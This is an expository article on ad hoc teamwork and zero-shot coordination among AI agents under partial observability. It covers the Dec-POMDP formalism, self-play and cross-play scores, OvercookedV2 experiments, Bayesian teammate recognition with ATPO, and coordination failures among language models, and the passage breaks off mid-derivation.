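# Coordinating with unfamiliar teammates under partial observability: drop-in robot soccer, military simulation and Hanabi

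## Joining a team without practice or a full view

A soccer player who joins a pickup game with strangers doesn't know their habits, such as who passes early and who stays back to defend. The player also sees only part of the field, and may not notice a defender closing in from behind until somebody shouts a warning. People still manage in such games, mostly by watching each other and trying things out. Researchers in artificial intelligence study the same two problems in robots and software agents. Ad hoc teamwork is cooperation with previously unknown teammates without joint training or agreed roles. Under partial observability, each agent receives only a local, possibly noisy view of the state of the world.

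The problem arises wherever agents from different makers work on the same job. *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of rescue robots that arrive at an earthquake site from different parts of the world. *JaxAHT* (2026), which describes a software library for this research, gives the example of a warehouse with robots from several manufacturers. The supplier of one of these robots cannot rewrite the software of the others.

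### The challenge and its assumptions

Stone and colleagues challenged other researchers to build an agent that can "efficiently and robustly collaborate with previously unknown teammates" on tasks to which each of them can contribute. The last condition excludes incompetent teammates. Under their definition, a teammate is competent if it belongs to at least one team, drawn from the pool of possible teammates, that reaches a minimum expected score.

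They also proposed a way to compare two candidate agents. An evaluator draws a task and a competent team of at least two members at random, removes one member at random, and records the team's score with each candidate in turn filling the gap. After many draws, the candidate with the higher total is the better ad hoc teammate for that pool of teammates and that range of tasks, though a different pool could reverse the order.

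Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research*, use "learner" for the agent under test, the only one the designer controls. They characterise ad hoc teamwork by three assumptions, which they illustrate with drop-in soccer, a match in which some or all of a team's players are strangers.

The learner and its teammates have no prior coordination, meaning that they have not trained together and nobody has assigned roles before play starts. The teammates may still know one another well, and the learner may arrive with general knowledge. In soccer, for example, it can notice that one teammate is fast, guess that this teammate will make a good striker, and play accordingly.

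The learner cannot alter its teammates' policies. A policy is a rule that gives an agent's action, or the probabilities of its actions, from what the agent has seen so far. The learner can influence what its teammates do, but only in ways their policies already allow. For example, a soccer player who keeps making runs down the left may draw more passes there if the passers are disposed to respond. Teammates may even improve with practice during the match, but no player can decide beforehand how the others will play.

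Finally, all agents share a common objective. They may also have individual aims, as long as these do not conflict with it. Mirsky and colleagues mention players whose contracts pay bonuses, to forwards for goals and to midfielders for assists. A forward with such a bonus may dribble when a pass looks safer, but still wants the team to win.

### The formal model

The usual mathematical model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP: a model of a team with one shared reward and separate local observations. In the notation of Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, a Dec-POMDP is the tuple

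$$(N, \mathcal{S}, \{\mathcal{A}^i\}, \mathcal{P}, \{\mathcal{O}^i\}, \Omega, \mu_0, R, \gamma).$$

Each symbol has a plain reading in soccer:

- $N$ is the number of agents on the team.
- $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states. One state fixes the position and movement of every player and of the ball.
- $\mathcal{A}^i$ is the set of actions open to agent $i$, such as walking, turning or kicking.
- $\mathcal{P}$ is the transition function. It gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the actions of all the agents. Opponents count as part of the environment, so their behaviour enters here.
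- $\mathcal{O}^i$ is the set of observations agent $i$ could receive, and $\Omega$ is the observation function, which determines what each agent observes in a given situation.
- $\mu_0$ gives the probabilities of the starting states.
- $R$ is the reward function. At each step it assigns a single number to the whole team, for instance 1 for a goal.
- $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number from 0 up to but not including 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

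At every time step $t$ the world is in some state $s_t$, which no agent receives as such. Agent $i$ receives its local observation $o_t^i$ and chooses an action $a_t^i$ at the same moment as the others choose theirs. The team collects its reward and the world moves to the next state. All that agent $i$ can act on is its action-observation history, everything it has seen and done so far:

$$h_t^i = (o_0^i, a_0^i, o_1^i, a_1^i, \ldots, o_t^i).$$

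The agent's local policy, written $\pi^i(a_t^i \mid h_t^i)$, is the rule that turns this history into probabilities over actions. Bernstein, Amato and colleagues (2014), in *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, draw such policies as trees. In one example, an agent moves left, moves left again if it then observes a wall on its right, and stays put on the last step if it next observes a wall on its left. Because the policy depends only on the history, the agent must use the same action probabilities in any two situations that produce the same history. For example, a player who has not seen the defender coming from behind acts as if the space might be empty.

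Write $\boldsymbol{\pi} = (\pi^1, \ldots, \pi^N)$ for the policies of the whole team and $\mathbf{a}_t$ for the actions its members take together at step $t$. The shared return is the expected sum of discounted rewards:

$$J(\boldsymbol{\pi}) = \mathbb{E}_{\boldsymbol{\pi}}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)\right].$$

This is narrower than the third assumption of Mirsky and colleagues, because a single reward function leaves no room for a forward's private bonus.

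Finding the best $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ is hard even for a planner who knows the whole model and writes every agent's policy. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that with two or more agents and a limited number of steps the problem is complete for nondeterministic exponential time. No algorithm can therefore solve every instance in time polynomial in the problem's size, and the worst cases most likely take doubly exponential time. Exact methods for a single agent with a partial view take only exponential time. An ad hoc learner faces a different difficulty because it does not know its teammates' policies. If it did, it could treat them as part of the environment and would be left with a single-agent problem, though perhaps a very large one.

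The learner's objective reflects this. In *JaxAHT* the learner is agent $e$, the other agents' policies are $\boldsymbol{\pi}^{-e}$, and the quantity to maximise is

$$J_{\text{AHT}}(\pi^e) = \mathbb{E}_{\boldsymbol{\pi}^{-e}}\left[J(\pi^e, \boldsymbol{\pi}^{-e})\right],$$

where the expectation runs over a set of teammates the learner did not meet in training. In practice this is usually the plain average over that set. A low average can mean a poor learner or merely weak teammates, so the library divides each score by the best return that any known partner achieves with the same teammates. That benchmark is itself an estimate, and the library's tests show that the usual way of computing it, training one fresh agent against each teammate, often puts it too low. A benchmark that is too low flatters the learner.

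### Self-play and cross-play

Two kinds of score recur throughout this research. Suppose two training runs each produce a pair of policies for a two-player game. Call the pairs $\boldsymbol{\pi}_1 = (\pi_1^1, \pi_1^2)$ and $\boldsymbol{\pi}_2 = (\pi_2^1, \pi_2^2)$, where the lower number marks the run and the upper number the seat at the table. The self-play score is the score of a policy paired with copies of itself, or with the partners it trained with:

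$$SP(\boldsymbol{\pi}_1) = J(\pi_1^1, \pi_1^2).$$

The cross-play score is the score when separately produced policies are paired. Wolski and colleagues average over the two possible seatings:

$$XP(\boldsymbol{\pi}_1, \boldsymbol{\pi}_2) = \frac{J(\pi_2^1, \pi_1^2) + J(\pi_1^1, \pi_2^2)}{2}.$$

Some papers, including *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (2025), leave out the factor of one half, so cross-play values under their definitions are twice as large.

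*A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which self-play and cross-play scores differ widely. Robots that meet head-on must both swerve right or both swerve left, and each training run settles on one side at random. If a safe pass scores 1 and a crash scores 0, robots from the same run always pass safely, so their self-play score is 1. Robots from different runs crash half the time, so the average cross-play score is 0.5. Both robots drive well, but they crash when they have learned different conventions. A convention is an agreed or learned meaning of an action that the rules do not fix.

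Researchers usually measure inter-seed cross-play, which pairs agents from separate runs of the same training method that differ only in their random seed. The gap between self-play and cross-play scores can be wide. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) reports results for Overcooked V2, a simulated kitchen in which agents cook and deliver dishes together. In one layout, where partners have to settle on a convention during play, ordinary self-play training averaged 145 with training partners and −81 across runs. By November 2026, coding agents, which are large language models with tools for writing and running programs, had also written policies as code for this layout. In the same table, those from Claude Fable 5.1 scored 174 in self-play and 172 across runs.

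However, two runs of the same program are not entirely unfamiliar partners, because they share an author and every setting but the seed. Wolski and colleagues tested whether this matters by building 22 variants of one training method, Other-Play, for the cooperative card game Yokai. They trained each variant eight times and discarded the eleven variants whose self-play scores were too low. Among the rest, policies from the same variant averaged 4.89 with each other and policies from different variants averaged 4.85, a difference well within the statistical error. This supports using the easier test, which pairs runs that differ only in seed (inter-seed cross-play), at least for one method in one game, with all the variants coming from a single research group. Chirra and colleagues treat high inter-seed cross-play scores as necessary but not sufficient for working with unseen partners.

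### Three research problems

Ad hoc teamwork is closely related to two other research areas, and papers in all three often use the same games. In one, joint multi-agent training, the designer controls every agent, trains them together so that each policy adapts to the others, and expects them to play together afterwards. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) explains that such training optimises the wrong thing if the agents will later meet new partners.

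Zero-shot coordination is the problem of producing policies that work with independently developed partners at first meeting. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) imagine several designers, such as the makers of different self-driving cars, who can agree on a learning rule but not on the strategies it produces. Their agents then meet once, with no chance to observe each other beforehand, but every agent has been designed to work with strangers. An ad hoc learner must cope with any capable teammate, including one whose designer never thought about newcomers, but it can study that teammate during play and adapt.

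Hu and colleagues illustrate the difference with a small game. Two agents each choose one of ten levers without seeing the other's choice. They receive 1 point if they choose the same lever from among nine of them, 0.9 if they both choose the tenth, and nothing if their choices differ. The levers have no labels, so two designers have no way to single out the same 1-point lever.

Joint training settles on one of the nine 1-point levers, and the pair earns 1 every time. Agents from different runs match with a probability of one in nine, for an expected reward of about 0.11. An ad hoc learner that joins one of these agents can do no better on the first pull, because its partner never picks the 0.9 lever and the learner has to guess among the other nine. If the game repeats and the partner sticks to its lever, a learner that can see the partner's choice will copy it and earn 1 from then on. Two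 agents designed for zero-shot coordination both pick the 0.9 lever, the only one that stands out, and earn 0.9 on the first pull.

Researchers disagree about how zero-shot coordination relates to ad hoc teamwork. Mirsky and colleagues class it as a special case in which all agents have identical rewards, while Hu and colleagues and Treutlein and colleagues present the two as related but different. Both positions are defensible. A single meeting between zero-shot agents satisfies all three assumptions of ad hoc teamwork, and an ad hoc learner that knew its partner was built to play with strangers would also pull the 0.9 lever. But zero-shot coordination is about finding a learning rule for all designers to adopt, which involves every agent in the game, whereas ad hoc teamwork is about designing only one. According to *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models*,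 zero-shot coordination originally required partners trained by the same algorithm, but later work allows partners trained by other algorithms and even people, which brings it close to ad hoc teamwork.

Accounts of adaptation in zero-shot coordination are also confusing, though compatible. Mirsky and colleagues write that it allows the learner no adaptation, and Hu and colleagues write that there is no time to update a policy after training. Treutlein and colleagues point out that the best zero-shot policies often establish conventions within a single game. A policy is a function of the history, so it can stay fixed while its actions respond to what the partner has just done.

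N-agent ad hoc teamwork falls between joint training and the single-learner case. In *An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the designer controls several members of the team, and the number of other teammates can vary.

### What the agents can see in three testbeds

In drop-in robot soccer, robots from different research groups form a team for one match, and each relies only on its own sensors and its teammates' radio messages. *Three years of the RoboCup standard platform league drop-in player competition* (Genter, Laue and Stone, 2016) lists what those messages had to contain in 2015, including the number of seconds since the robot last saw the ball and how confident it was about its position on the field. Robots would not need to share this information if they could all see everything.

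Military simulations place unmanned vehicles in combat and search missions. In simulated air combat, an aircraft's sensors measure the position, heading and speed of other aircraft and missiles within range, with some error. The aircraft loses track of them when they leave that range, and it cannot observe an opponent's plans.

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players help one another with a limited supply of hints. Each player sees everyone else's cards but not their own.

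Mirsky and colleagues class all three domains as having partial or noisy observability, because each agent has access only to its local observations. The domains differ in whether a teammate can see what an agent is missing. In Hanabi, a partner can always see the cards a player cannot and can hint at them, whereas a loose ball in soccer or a distant aircraft in a military simulation may be out of everyone's view.

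## Why local observation makes unfamiliar teammates harder to work with

A learner that joins strangers has to work out how they play, and most of its evidence is what they do. Local observation weakens that evidence. The argument has four steps:

1. A teammate chooses its actions from its own action-observation history, and the learner never receives most of that history.
2. The same action can therefore come from several combinations of type and private observation. (A type is a hypothesis about a teammate's policy, usually one from a prepared library.)
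3. Each action tells the learner less about the type, so identification takes longer and sometimes fails.
4. Play continues in the meantime, and the learner must act without knowing its partner.

Suppose a midfielder may be one of two types. A presser runs at the nearest opponent, and a dodger runs into the space on the opposite side from that opponent. The learner sees the midfielder run left. If it also sees the opponent on the left, it can tell that the midfielder is a presser. If other players block its view of the opponent, the run fits equally well with a presser who has an opponent on the left or a dodger who has one on the right.

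In symbols, let $h$ be the learner's history, $g$ a private history that the teammate might have, and $\pi_\theta$ the policy of type $\theta$. The probability the learner should give to action $a$, if the teammate is of type $\theta$, is

$$P(a \mid \theta, h) = \sum_{g} P(g \mid \theta, h)\, \pi_\theta(a \mid g).$$

The learner compares two types by the ratio of these probabilities. If it knows what the teammate has seen, the sum has one term and the ratio compares the two policies directly. Otherwise, the ratio compares their averages over what the teammate might have seen, and two very different policies can have similar averages.

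The learner may also fail to see what another agent did. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017), a survey of methods for predicting what other agents will do, compares chess, poker and robot soccer. In chess, everybody sees the whole board and every move. In poker, players cannot see one another's private cards. In robot soccer, a player may have to infer that a pass took place from changes in the ball's position, speed and direction.

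Rahman, Carlucho and colleagues (2022) point out in *A General Learning Framework for Open Ad Hoc Teamwork* that a teammate who is out of sight still affects the result, so the learner must estimate that teammate's actions too. They compared several ways of jointly estimating the state of the environment, which teammates are present and what those teammates do. Particle filters, which keep many weighted guesses about the hidden situation, were best at detecting unseen teammates, but they did not earn the highest returns because they represented the rest of the situation and the teammates' actions less accurately.

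### A worked example

Suppose a teammate is equally likely to be either of two types. At every step, one type goes left with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, whatever happened before. If the learner sees the actions, each move to the left multiplies the odds in favour of the left-leaning type by 0.9/0.1 = 9, so two such moves give odds of 81 to 1.

Now suppose the learner has a poor view and its reports of "left" or "right" are correct only 70% of the time. A left-leaning teammate produces a report of "left" either by going left and being seen correctly or by going right and being misread, with a total probability of

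$$0.9 \times 0.7 + 0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.66.$$

For the right-leaning type the figure is 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.34. Each report of "left" now multiplies the odds by 0.66/0.34, or about 1.94. Six reports in a row give odds of about 53 to 1, so the learner needs seven to pass 81 to 1.

Seven reports are enough only if they all agree. A report of "right" divides the odds by the same factor that a report of "left" multiplies them by, so the odds depend on how many more reports there are of one than of the other. With a left-leaning teammate and a clear view, reaching a lead of two takes 2/(0.9 − 0.1) = 2.5 steps on average. With the poor view, reaching a lead of seven takes 7/(0.66 − 0.34), or about 22 steps.

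The presser and the dodger are harder to tell apart. Let the cue be $x$ when the opponent is on the left and $y$ when it is on the right, with equal probability at each step. The presser goes left on $x$ and right on $y$, and the dodger does the reverse, so both go left half the time. If the learner never sees the cue, each action multiplies its odds by 0.5/0.5 = 1, and the odds stay the same however many actions it observes.

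Some evidence about the cue breaks the tie. If the learner glimpses the opponent at each step and places it on the correct side 70% of the time, each run towards the reported side multiplies the odds for the presser by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33. Six such runs take the odds past 81 to 1. The learner may have to take extra actions to get these glimpses. Mirsky and colleagues include such knowledge-producing actions among those a learner can take, but a robot that turns to look at an opponent may lose sight of the ball.

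A complete tie is an extreme case, since real types usually differ in more than one response. But partial ties should be common, because sensible players of any type react to what they see.

### Acting before the answer is clear

Uncertainty about a teammate hurts performance only when the best response depends on the teammate's type. If the midfielder is a presser, the learner should cover the space behind it, but if the midfielder is a dodger, the learner should probably challenge the opponent itself.

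In *RecBayes*, Ribeiro, Oren and colleagues (2025) measured this difficulty in two grid games, one about gathering apples and the other about surrounding prey. Their learner saw only a five-by-five-cell window and received no record of its teammates' actions. It used its own history to estimate which known team and task it had joined, then mixed the policies prepared for each possibility according to that estimate. The researchers told other agents their team and task at the start and compared how many steps each agent needed.

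Uncertainty about the team alone added few steps. On the larger grid of the prey game, one version of the learner averaged 32.7 steps, against 31.8 for an agent that knew the team. In the apple game, the averages were 19.3 and 15.7. Uncertainty about the task added far more steps, with averages of 78.7 against 17.5 in the prey game and 66.5 against 33.7 in the apple game. The 78.7 average had a standard deviation of 186 steps, so a few very long episodes probably account for much of it.

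A "task" in these experiments usually specified the side from which each agent had to approach a target, such as north or east, so it resembles an agreement about roles. Not knowing the task hurt performance more than not knowing the team, even though the learner identified tasks sooner. This is probably because an agent on the wrong side of the target gets in the way at once, whereas teammates using any of the three team strategies head for a target and need much the same help.

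### What the complexity results apply to

Planning for a Dec-POMDP team is complete for nondeterministic exponential time (NEXP). The proof shows how separate views make planning difficult, though the theorem may not explain why unfamiliar teammates are hard to work with. Bernstein and colleagues started from a puzzle in which a square board must be filled with tiles so that neighbours match. The board can be enormous because the puzzle's description gives only the length of a side and the matching rules.

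Each puzzle becomes a game for two agents. The environment picks two positions at random and shows each agent one of them, and each agent then chooses a tile for its position. The pair loses a point if the two tiles could not belong to one correct tiling, for instance because the positions are adjacent and the tiles clash. Neither agent knows the other's position, so the pair can be sure of avoiding the penalty only if both agents choose tiles from the same complete solution to the puzzle. If both agents could see both positions, they would need only two tiles that fit together.

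The single-agent version of this problem is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Planning for a POMDP is complete for PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, and most theorists believe it is easier than planning for a team. In a longer version of the paper, Bernstein and colleagues proved that planning for two agents is NEXP-complete even when their combined observations would reveal the exact state. Both comparisons assume that the game has fewer steps than states. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) contains a proof that the problem with jointly revealing observations drops to NP-complete if no agent's actions also affect the part of the world that another agent controls or observes.

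However, these theorems about teams apply to a planner who chooses every agent's policy. A newcomer that knows the other agents' fixed policies only has to solve a POMDP. According to *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments* (2019), this is true no matter how the other agents' actions depend on their histories.

The hidden state of that POMDP includes the teammates' past observations as well as the state of the world. If a teammate receives one of two possible observations at each step, it has more than a million possible observation histories after 20 steps. *Solving infinite-horizon Dec-POMDPs using Finite State Controllers within JESP* (You, Thomas and colleagues, 2021) avoids this growth by representing each teammate as a finite-state controller, a machine with a fixed number of memory states that switches between them as it receives observations. The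 newcomer then has to track each teammate's current memory state instead of its full observation history.

The difficulty specific to the newcomer therefore comes from its teammates' unknown policies and the private histories those policies depend on. Even an unknown policy fits the single-agent model if the newcomer has a complete list of candidates, because the choice among them is then one more hidden variable. *Making Friends in the Dark* (Ribeiro, Martinho and colleagues, 2023) defines ad hoc teamwork under partial observability this way. Its learner is given $K$ possible combinations of task and teammates, and it uses its own actions and observations to update its beliefs about which one it faces. The computation grows only in proportion to $K$.

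The teammate may also be of a type missing from the learner's list. The learner's beliefs always add up to one over the types it has, and *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* warns that such beliefs cannot reveal that the list is wrong. In the worked example, a teammate who decides by tossing a fair coin matches neither type, yet a learner with a clear view would still take only four moves on average to reach odds of 81 to 1 in favour of one of them.

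### Failures under full observation

Strangers also fail to coordinate when everybody can see everything, as with the swerving robots and the ten levers. In the original version of Overcooked, the simulated cooking game, each agent sees the whole kitchen. For *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) trained ten agents separately on Counter Circuit, one of the original layouts. The agents scored an average of 163 in self-play and 59 in cross-play.

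Gessler and colleagues suspected that most of this gap came from unfamiliar situations rather than from conventions. Separately trained agents move a little differently, or put plates on different counters, and so leave a partner in situations that didn't come up in its training. To test this, they paired agents from separate runs, saved every tenth state of the resulting games and used those states as starting points for more self-play training. No agent trained with a partner from another run. Cross-play scores rose from 59 to 140 on Counter Circuit, from 138 to 193 on a second layout and from 96 to 198 on a third. The other two layouts had almost no gap to begin with.

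They concluded that the original Overcooked is unsuitable as a benchmark for zero-shot coordination, because agents can do well in it mainly by learning to handle more situations. The results support this explanation for most of the gap between self-play and cross-play scores. After the extra training, the gap was still 44 points on Counter Circuit and 71 on the third layout, so some other difficulty may remain there.

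Unfamiliar partners can fail even without hidden information, but local observation adds to the problem. Gessler and colleagues note that under full observation, each agent can work out the best joint plans from the current state alone, and a capable pair fails only if the two choose plans that clash immediately. When one agent's choice depends on something its partner cannot see, the partner must also interpret that choice.

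They built OvercookedV2 to require such interpretation. Narrowing the agents' view was not enough, because on the original layouts, self-play agents with a narrow view scored at least as well as earlier agents with a full view. If a kitchen started and behaved the same way every time, agents could memorise a sequence of actions and ignore their observations. OvercookedV2 therefore draws a recipe at random and displays it on an indicator that only nearby agents can see.

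In the experiments, an agent saw two cells in each direction and started at a random position. A correct dish earned 20 points and a wrong one lost 20. Without this penalty, a cook could ignore its partner and deliver the two possible recipes in turn.

Gessler and colleagues designed three kinds of layout, each in two sizes:

- In Grounded Coordination, one agent sees the recipe and the other cooks. The first agent can press a button that displays the recipe to the cook, which costs points, or it can try to signal for free.
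- Test-Time Protocol Formation has no button, but the agents learn when a delivery was correct and can use this to settle on a signal during play.
- In Demo Cook there is neither a button nor feedback. An agent that does not know the recipe has to infer it from the ingredients its partner puts in the pot.

The table gives average self-play scores and then cross-play scores. "Extra states" refers to the training from saved states. Other-Play here randomly swaps the two recipe ingredients in each agent's observations during training, which makes signals tied to one ingredient unreliable. Fictitious Co-Play trains one agent to work with self-play agents from several stages of their training.

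| Layout | Self-play training | Extra states | Other-Play | Fictitious Co-Play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded, simple | 154 / −55 | 156 / −17 | 122 / 4 | 64 / 46 |
| Grounded, ring | 164 / −12 | 165 / −16 | 121 / −9 | 86 / 6 |
| Test-time, simple | 145 / −81 | 161 / −55 | 121 / −3 | 35 / 6 |
| Test-time, wide | 194 / −30 | 137 / −12 | 175 / −11 | 95 / 23 |
| Demo, simple | 172 / 36 | 170 / 112 | 149 / 47 | 22 / 1 |
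| Demo, wide | 195 / 40 | 192 / 60 | 162 / 62 | 45 / 13 |

On the simple Grounded layout, a score of 154 points amounts to nearly eight more correct dishes than wrong ones, and a score of −55 to almost three more wrong than correct. Recordings showed that trained pairs avoided the penalty for using the button by relying on a private signal, such as an ingredient on the middle counter. New partners didn't understand the signal or misread it, so the agents stalled or kept delivering the wrong dish.

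Extra starting states helped much less here than in the original game. Their best result was on the simple Demo layout, where cross-play rose from 36 to 112. Wider experience may have helped there because an ingredient in the pot is part of the recipe, so a partner can understand it without any earlier agreement.

OvercookedV2 differs from the original in several ways, including the penalty, and the scores could hardly have fallen so low without it. A cleaner test of local observation would compare cross-play scores on the same layout when both agents can see the recipe and when only one can. The low scores also reflect the training methods of the time. Chirra and colleagues report that programs written by Claude Fable 5.1 later averaged 134 in both self-play and cross-play on the simple Grounded layout.

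### Asking the teammate

A teammate that can see what the learner is missing could pass the information on. In theory, this helps a great deal. *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (2011) proves that free communication reduces team planning from NEXP-complete to PSPACE-complete, because agents that share every observation can act like a single agent. But communication is seldom free. Two robots pushing a box together may lose pushing time whenever they stop to exchange information.

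The proof also lets one planner choose how the whole team communicates, which a team of strangers can't rely on. Mirsky and colleagues distinguish protocols that everyone knows in advance, such as the hints in Hanabi, from protocols the learner has to work out during the task. Messages can be wrong even when their format is fixed, as some robots' were in the drop-in soccer matches.

Sometimes the environment alone determines what a signal means. In a small game by Gessler and colleagues, Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons, which lights a numbered bulb. Whichever button she presses, whether the bulb's number is odd or even tells Bob which animal she saw, so they don't need a prior agreement. Bobs trained in self-play still failed with new Alices because they had learned only the bulbs their own Alice used. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random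 got a perfect score with every new Alice.

Agents that can talk freely can settle meanings as they go, but they do not always do so. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) tested 32 language models on six-by-six mazes. Two agents each received a map with about half the cells hidden, could write whatever they liked, and had to agree on every move. The researchers also gave both partial maps to a single model, to distinguish trouble combining the maps from trouble working together. Nearly all the models did worse with a copy of themselves than alone. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the size of the drop is probably out of date.

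In one failed conversation, two copies of Grok 3 exchanged coordinates, but one gave the row first and the other gave the column first. The opening messages did not reveal the mismatch because the start, (1,1), and the goal, (5,5), read the same either way. OpenAI's o3, which did better, began by defining a coordinate system, stating its position and asking for the cells it could not see. GPT-4.1 mini explained only the symbols on its map. When Davidson and colleagues had a stronger model write the opening messages before a weaker one took over, much of the drop in performance disappeared.

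## Recognising a teammate from incomplete evidence

Most methods for recognising teammates give the learner experience with, or models of, many possible teammates beforehand. The learner then narrows down the possibilities during play. The methods differ mainly in what the learner needs to observe before and during the match.

### The Bayesian update

In the simplest case, the learner sees the whole state and every action. It holds a probability $p_t(\theta)$ for each type $\theta$ and revises it by Bayes' rule when the teammate takes action $a_t^-$ in state $s_t$:

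$$p_{t+1}(\theta) = \frac{p_t(\theta)\, \pi_\theta(a_t^- \mid s_t)}{\sum_{\theta'} p_t(\theta')\, \pi_{\theta'}(a_t^- \mid s_t)}.$$

The factor $\pi_\theta(a_t^- \mid s_t)$ is the probability that a teammate of type $\theta$ would have acted this way, and the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to one. PLASTIC-Policy, a method for simulated soccer, uses a version of this rule.

Under partial observability, the learner may know neither $s_t$ nor $a_t^-$. It has only its own action $a_t$ and its next observation $o_{t+1}$, so it asks how well each hypothesis predicted that observation. Ribeiro and colleagues derive the update for a list of $K$ models, each of which combines a task with a set of teammates:

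$$p_{t+1}(k) = \frac{1}{\rho}\, p_t(k) \sum_{s,s'} b_t^k(s)\, T_k(s' \mid s, a_t)\, \Omega_k(o_{t+1} \mid s', a_t).$$

- $p_t(k)$ is the learner's present belief in model $k$.
- $b_t^k(s)$ is the probability that the world is in state $s$ if model $k$ is correct. The learner keeps a separate belief of this kind for every model.
- $T_k(s' \mid s, a_t)$ is the probability that the world then moves to state $s'$.
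- $\Omega_k(o_{t+1} \mid s', a_t)$ is the probability of the learner's observation in that new state.
- $\rho$ makes the beliefs add up to one.

The teammate's unseen action is inside $T_k$, which averages over everything the teammate might have done:

$$T_k(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_{a^-} \mathcal{P}_k(s' \mid s, a, a^-)\, \pi_k(a^- \mid s).$$

The learner also revises its belief about the state under each model:

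$$b_{t+1}^k(s') \propto \Omega_k(o_{t+1} \mid s', a_t) \sum_s T_k(s' \mid s, a_t)\, b_t^k(s).$$

Suppose a teammate in the middle of a corridor is equally likely to be a north-goer or a south-goer. Each type goes its preferred way with probability 0.8 and the other way with probability 0.2. The learner watches only the north end, where it notices a teammate 90% of the time, and it sees nobody. The probability of seeing nobody is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.28 with a north-goer and 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.82 with a south-goer. The learner's belief that the teammate is a north-goer therefore falls from 50% to 0.28/1.10, or about 25%, even though it saw neither the teammate nor the move. The learner also now has a different position estimate for each type, with a 29% chance that a north-goer is at the north end unnoticed and a 2% chance that a south-goer is.

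The term $\pi_k(a^- \mid s)$ is a simplification because it makes the teammate's action depend on the true state. This version of the update therefore assumes that the learner has a limited view while its teammates see everything. If the teammates also have only local views, the hidden state has to include their private histories.

### ATPO: a library of models

In *Making Friends in the Dark*, Ribeiro and colleagues built a complete method around this update and called it ATPO, for Ad hoc Teamwork for Partially Observable environments. It works as follows:

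1. The designer writes a library of $K$ POMDPs, one for each combination of task and teammates, with the teammates' policies built into the transition probabilities. The models may have different states, but the learner's possible actions and observations must be the same in all of them.
2. A standard POMDP solver, Perseus, computes an approximately optimal policy $\hat\pi_k$ for each model.
3. The learner joins the team with a prior belief $p_0(k)$ over the library.
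4. At each step, it weights the prepared policies by its beliefs and draws an action from the mixture:

$$\pi_t(a \mid h_t) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_t(k)\, \hat\pi_k(a \mid b_t^k).$$

5. It receives an observation, updates $p_t$ and every $b_t^k$, and returns to step 4.

During play, the learner never receives the full state, its teammates' actions or a reward signal. However, the library already contains the reward function of every task, the policies of every team and a model of the learner's sensors, so the designer has to know all of these in advance.

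Ribeiro and colleagues tested ATPO in 11 domains. They count 70 POMDPs in total, although the libraries they list add up to 68. The domains included two versions of a navigation task (open grids and maps with walls), a prey-catching game, an abandoned power plant and Overcooked. In each of 32 trials per domain, they drew one model from that domain's library, paired the learner with a teammate and added up the reward over 50 to 85 steps.

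The table gives the average total reward. The "Known model" agent has the same limited view but is told the correct model. The "Random model" agent has ATPO's library but at each step follows a policy chosen from it at random.

| Domain | What varied | Known model | ATPO | Random model | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | task | 93.4 | 86.5 | 39.9 | 5.9 |
| Pursuit | task | 88.0 | 82.6 | 47.6 | 14.6 |
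| Pursuit | teammate | 87.0 | 86.4 | 81.3 | −7.7 |
| Pursuit | both | 84.4 | 82.7 | 35.3 | 20.7 |
| Power plant | task | 95.1 | 94.8 | 93.8 | 47.4 |
| NTU map | task | 97.3 | 97.2 | 97.3 | 88.0 |
| ISR map | task | 91.2 | 82.6 | 60.6 | −23.3 |
| MIT map | task | 84.1 | 83.7 | 83.8 | −71.4 |
| Pentagon map | task | 90.6 | 81.2 | 53.3 | −45.9 |
| CIT map | task | 85.1 | 75.7 | 69.9 | −81.3 |
| Overcooked | teammate | 39.0 | 25.3 | 27.9 | −46.8 |

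ATPO scored between 84% and 99.7% on a scale where random actions score 0% and an agent that knows the model and sees the full state scores 100%. On average, the correct model became the most likely one after about five steps, and its probability reached about 70% after ten steps and about 90% after twenty. As the gridworld library grew from 2 models to 32, ATPO's relative score fell gradually but stayed above 70%.

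BOPA, an earlier Bayesian method that sees the full state but not the teammates' actions, outscored ATPO by 0.6 to 10.2 points in nine of the ten domains where BOPA could run. The gap roughly measures how much ATPO's limited view lowered its score.

The results are much stronger for recognising tasks than for recognising teammates. ATPO's large gains over choosing a model at random all came in domains where the task varied. Only the teammate varied in one version of Pursuit, where ATPO was 5 points better than the random choice, and in Overcooked, where it was about 3 points worse. Both differences are smaller than their standard errors. The teammates in those two libraries may have needed similar help, which would leave little to gain from telling them apart.

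An earlier version of the work, by Ribeiro, Martinho and colleagues (2022), in *Assisting Unknown Teammates in Unknown Tasks*, contains a bound on what the learner loses by not knowing the model. Let $k^*$ be the correct model, $R_{\max}$ the largest reward and $L_t$ the expected loss at step $t$ compared with acting optimally under $k^*$. Comparing ATPO with an agent that is certain of $k^*$ from the start gives

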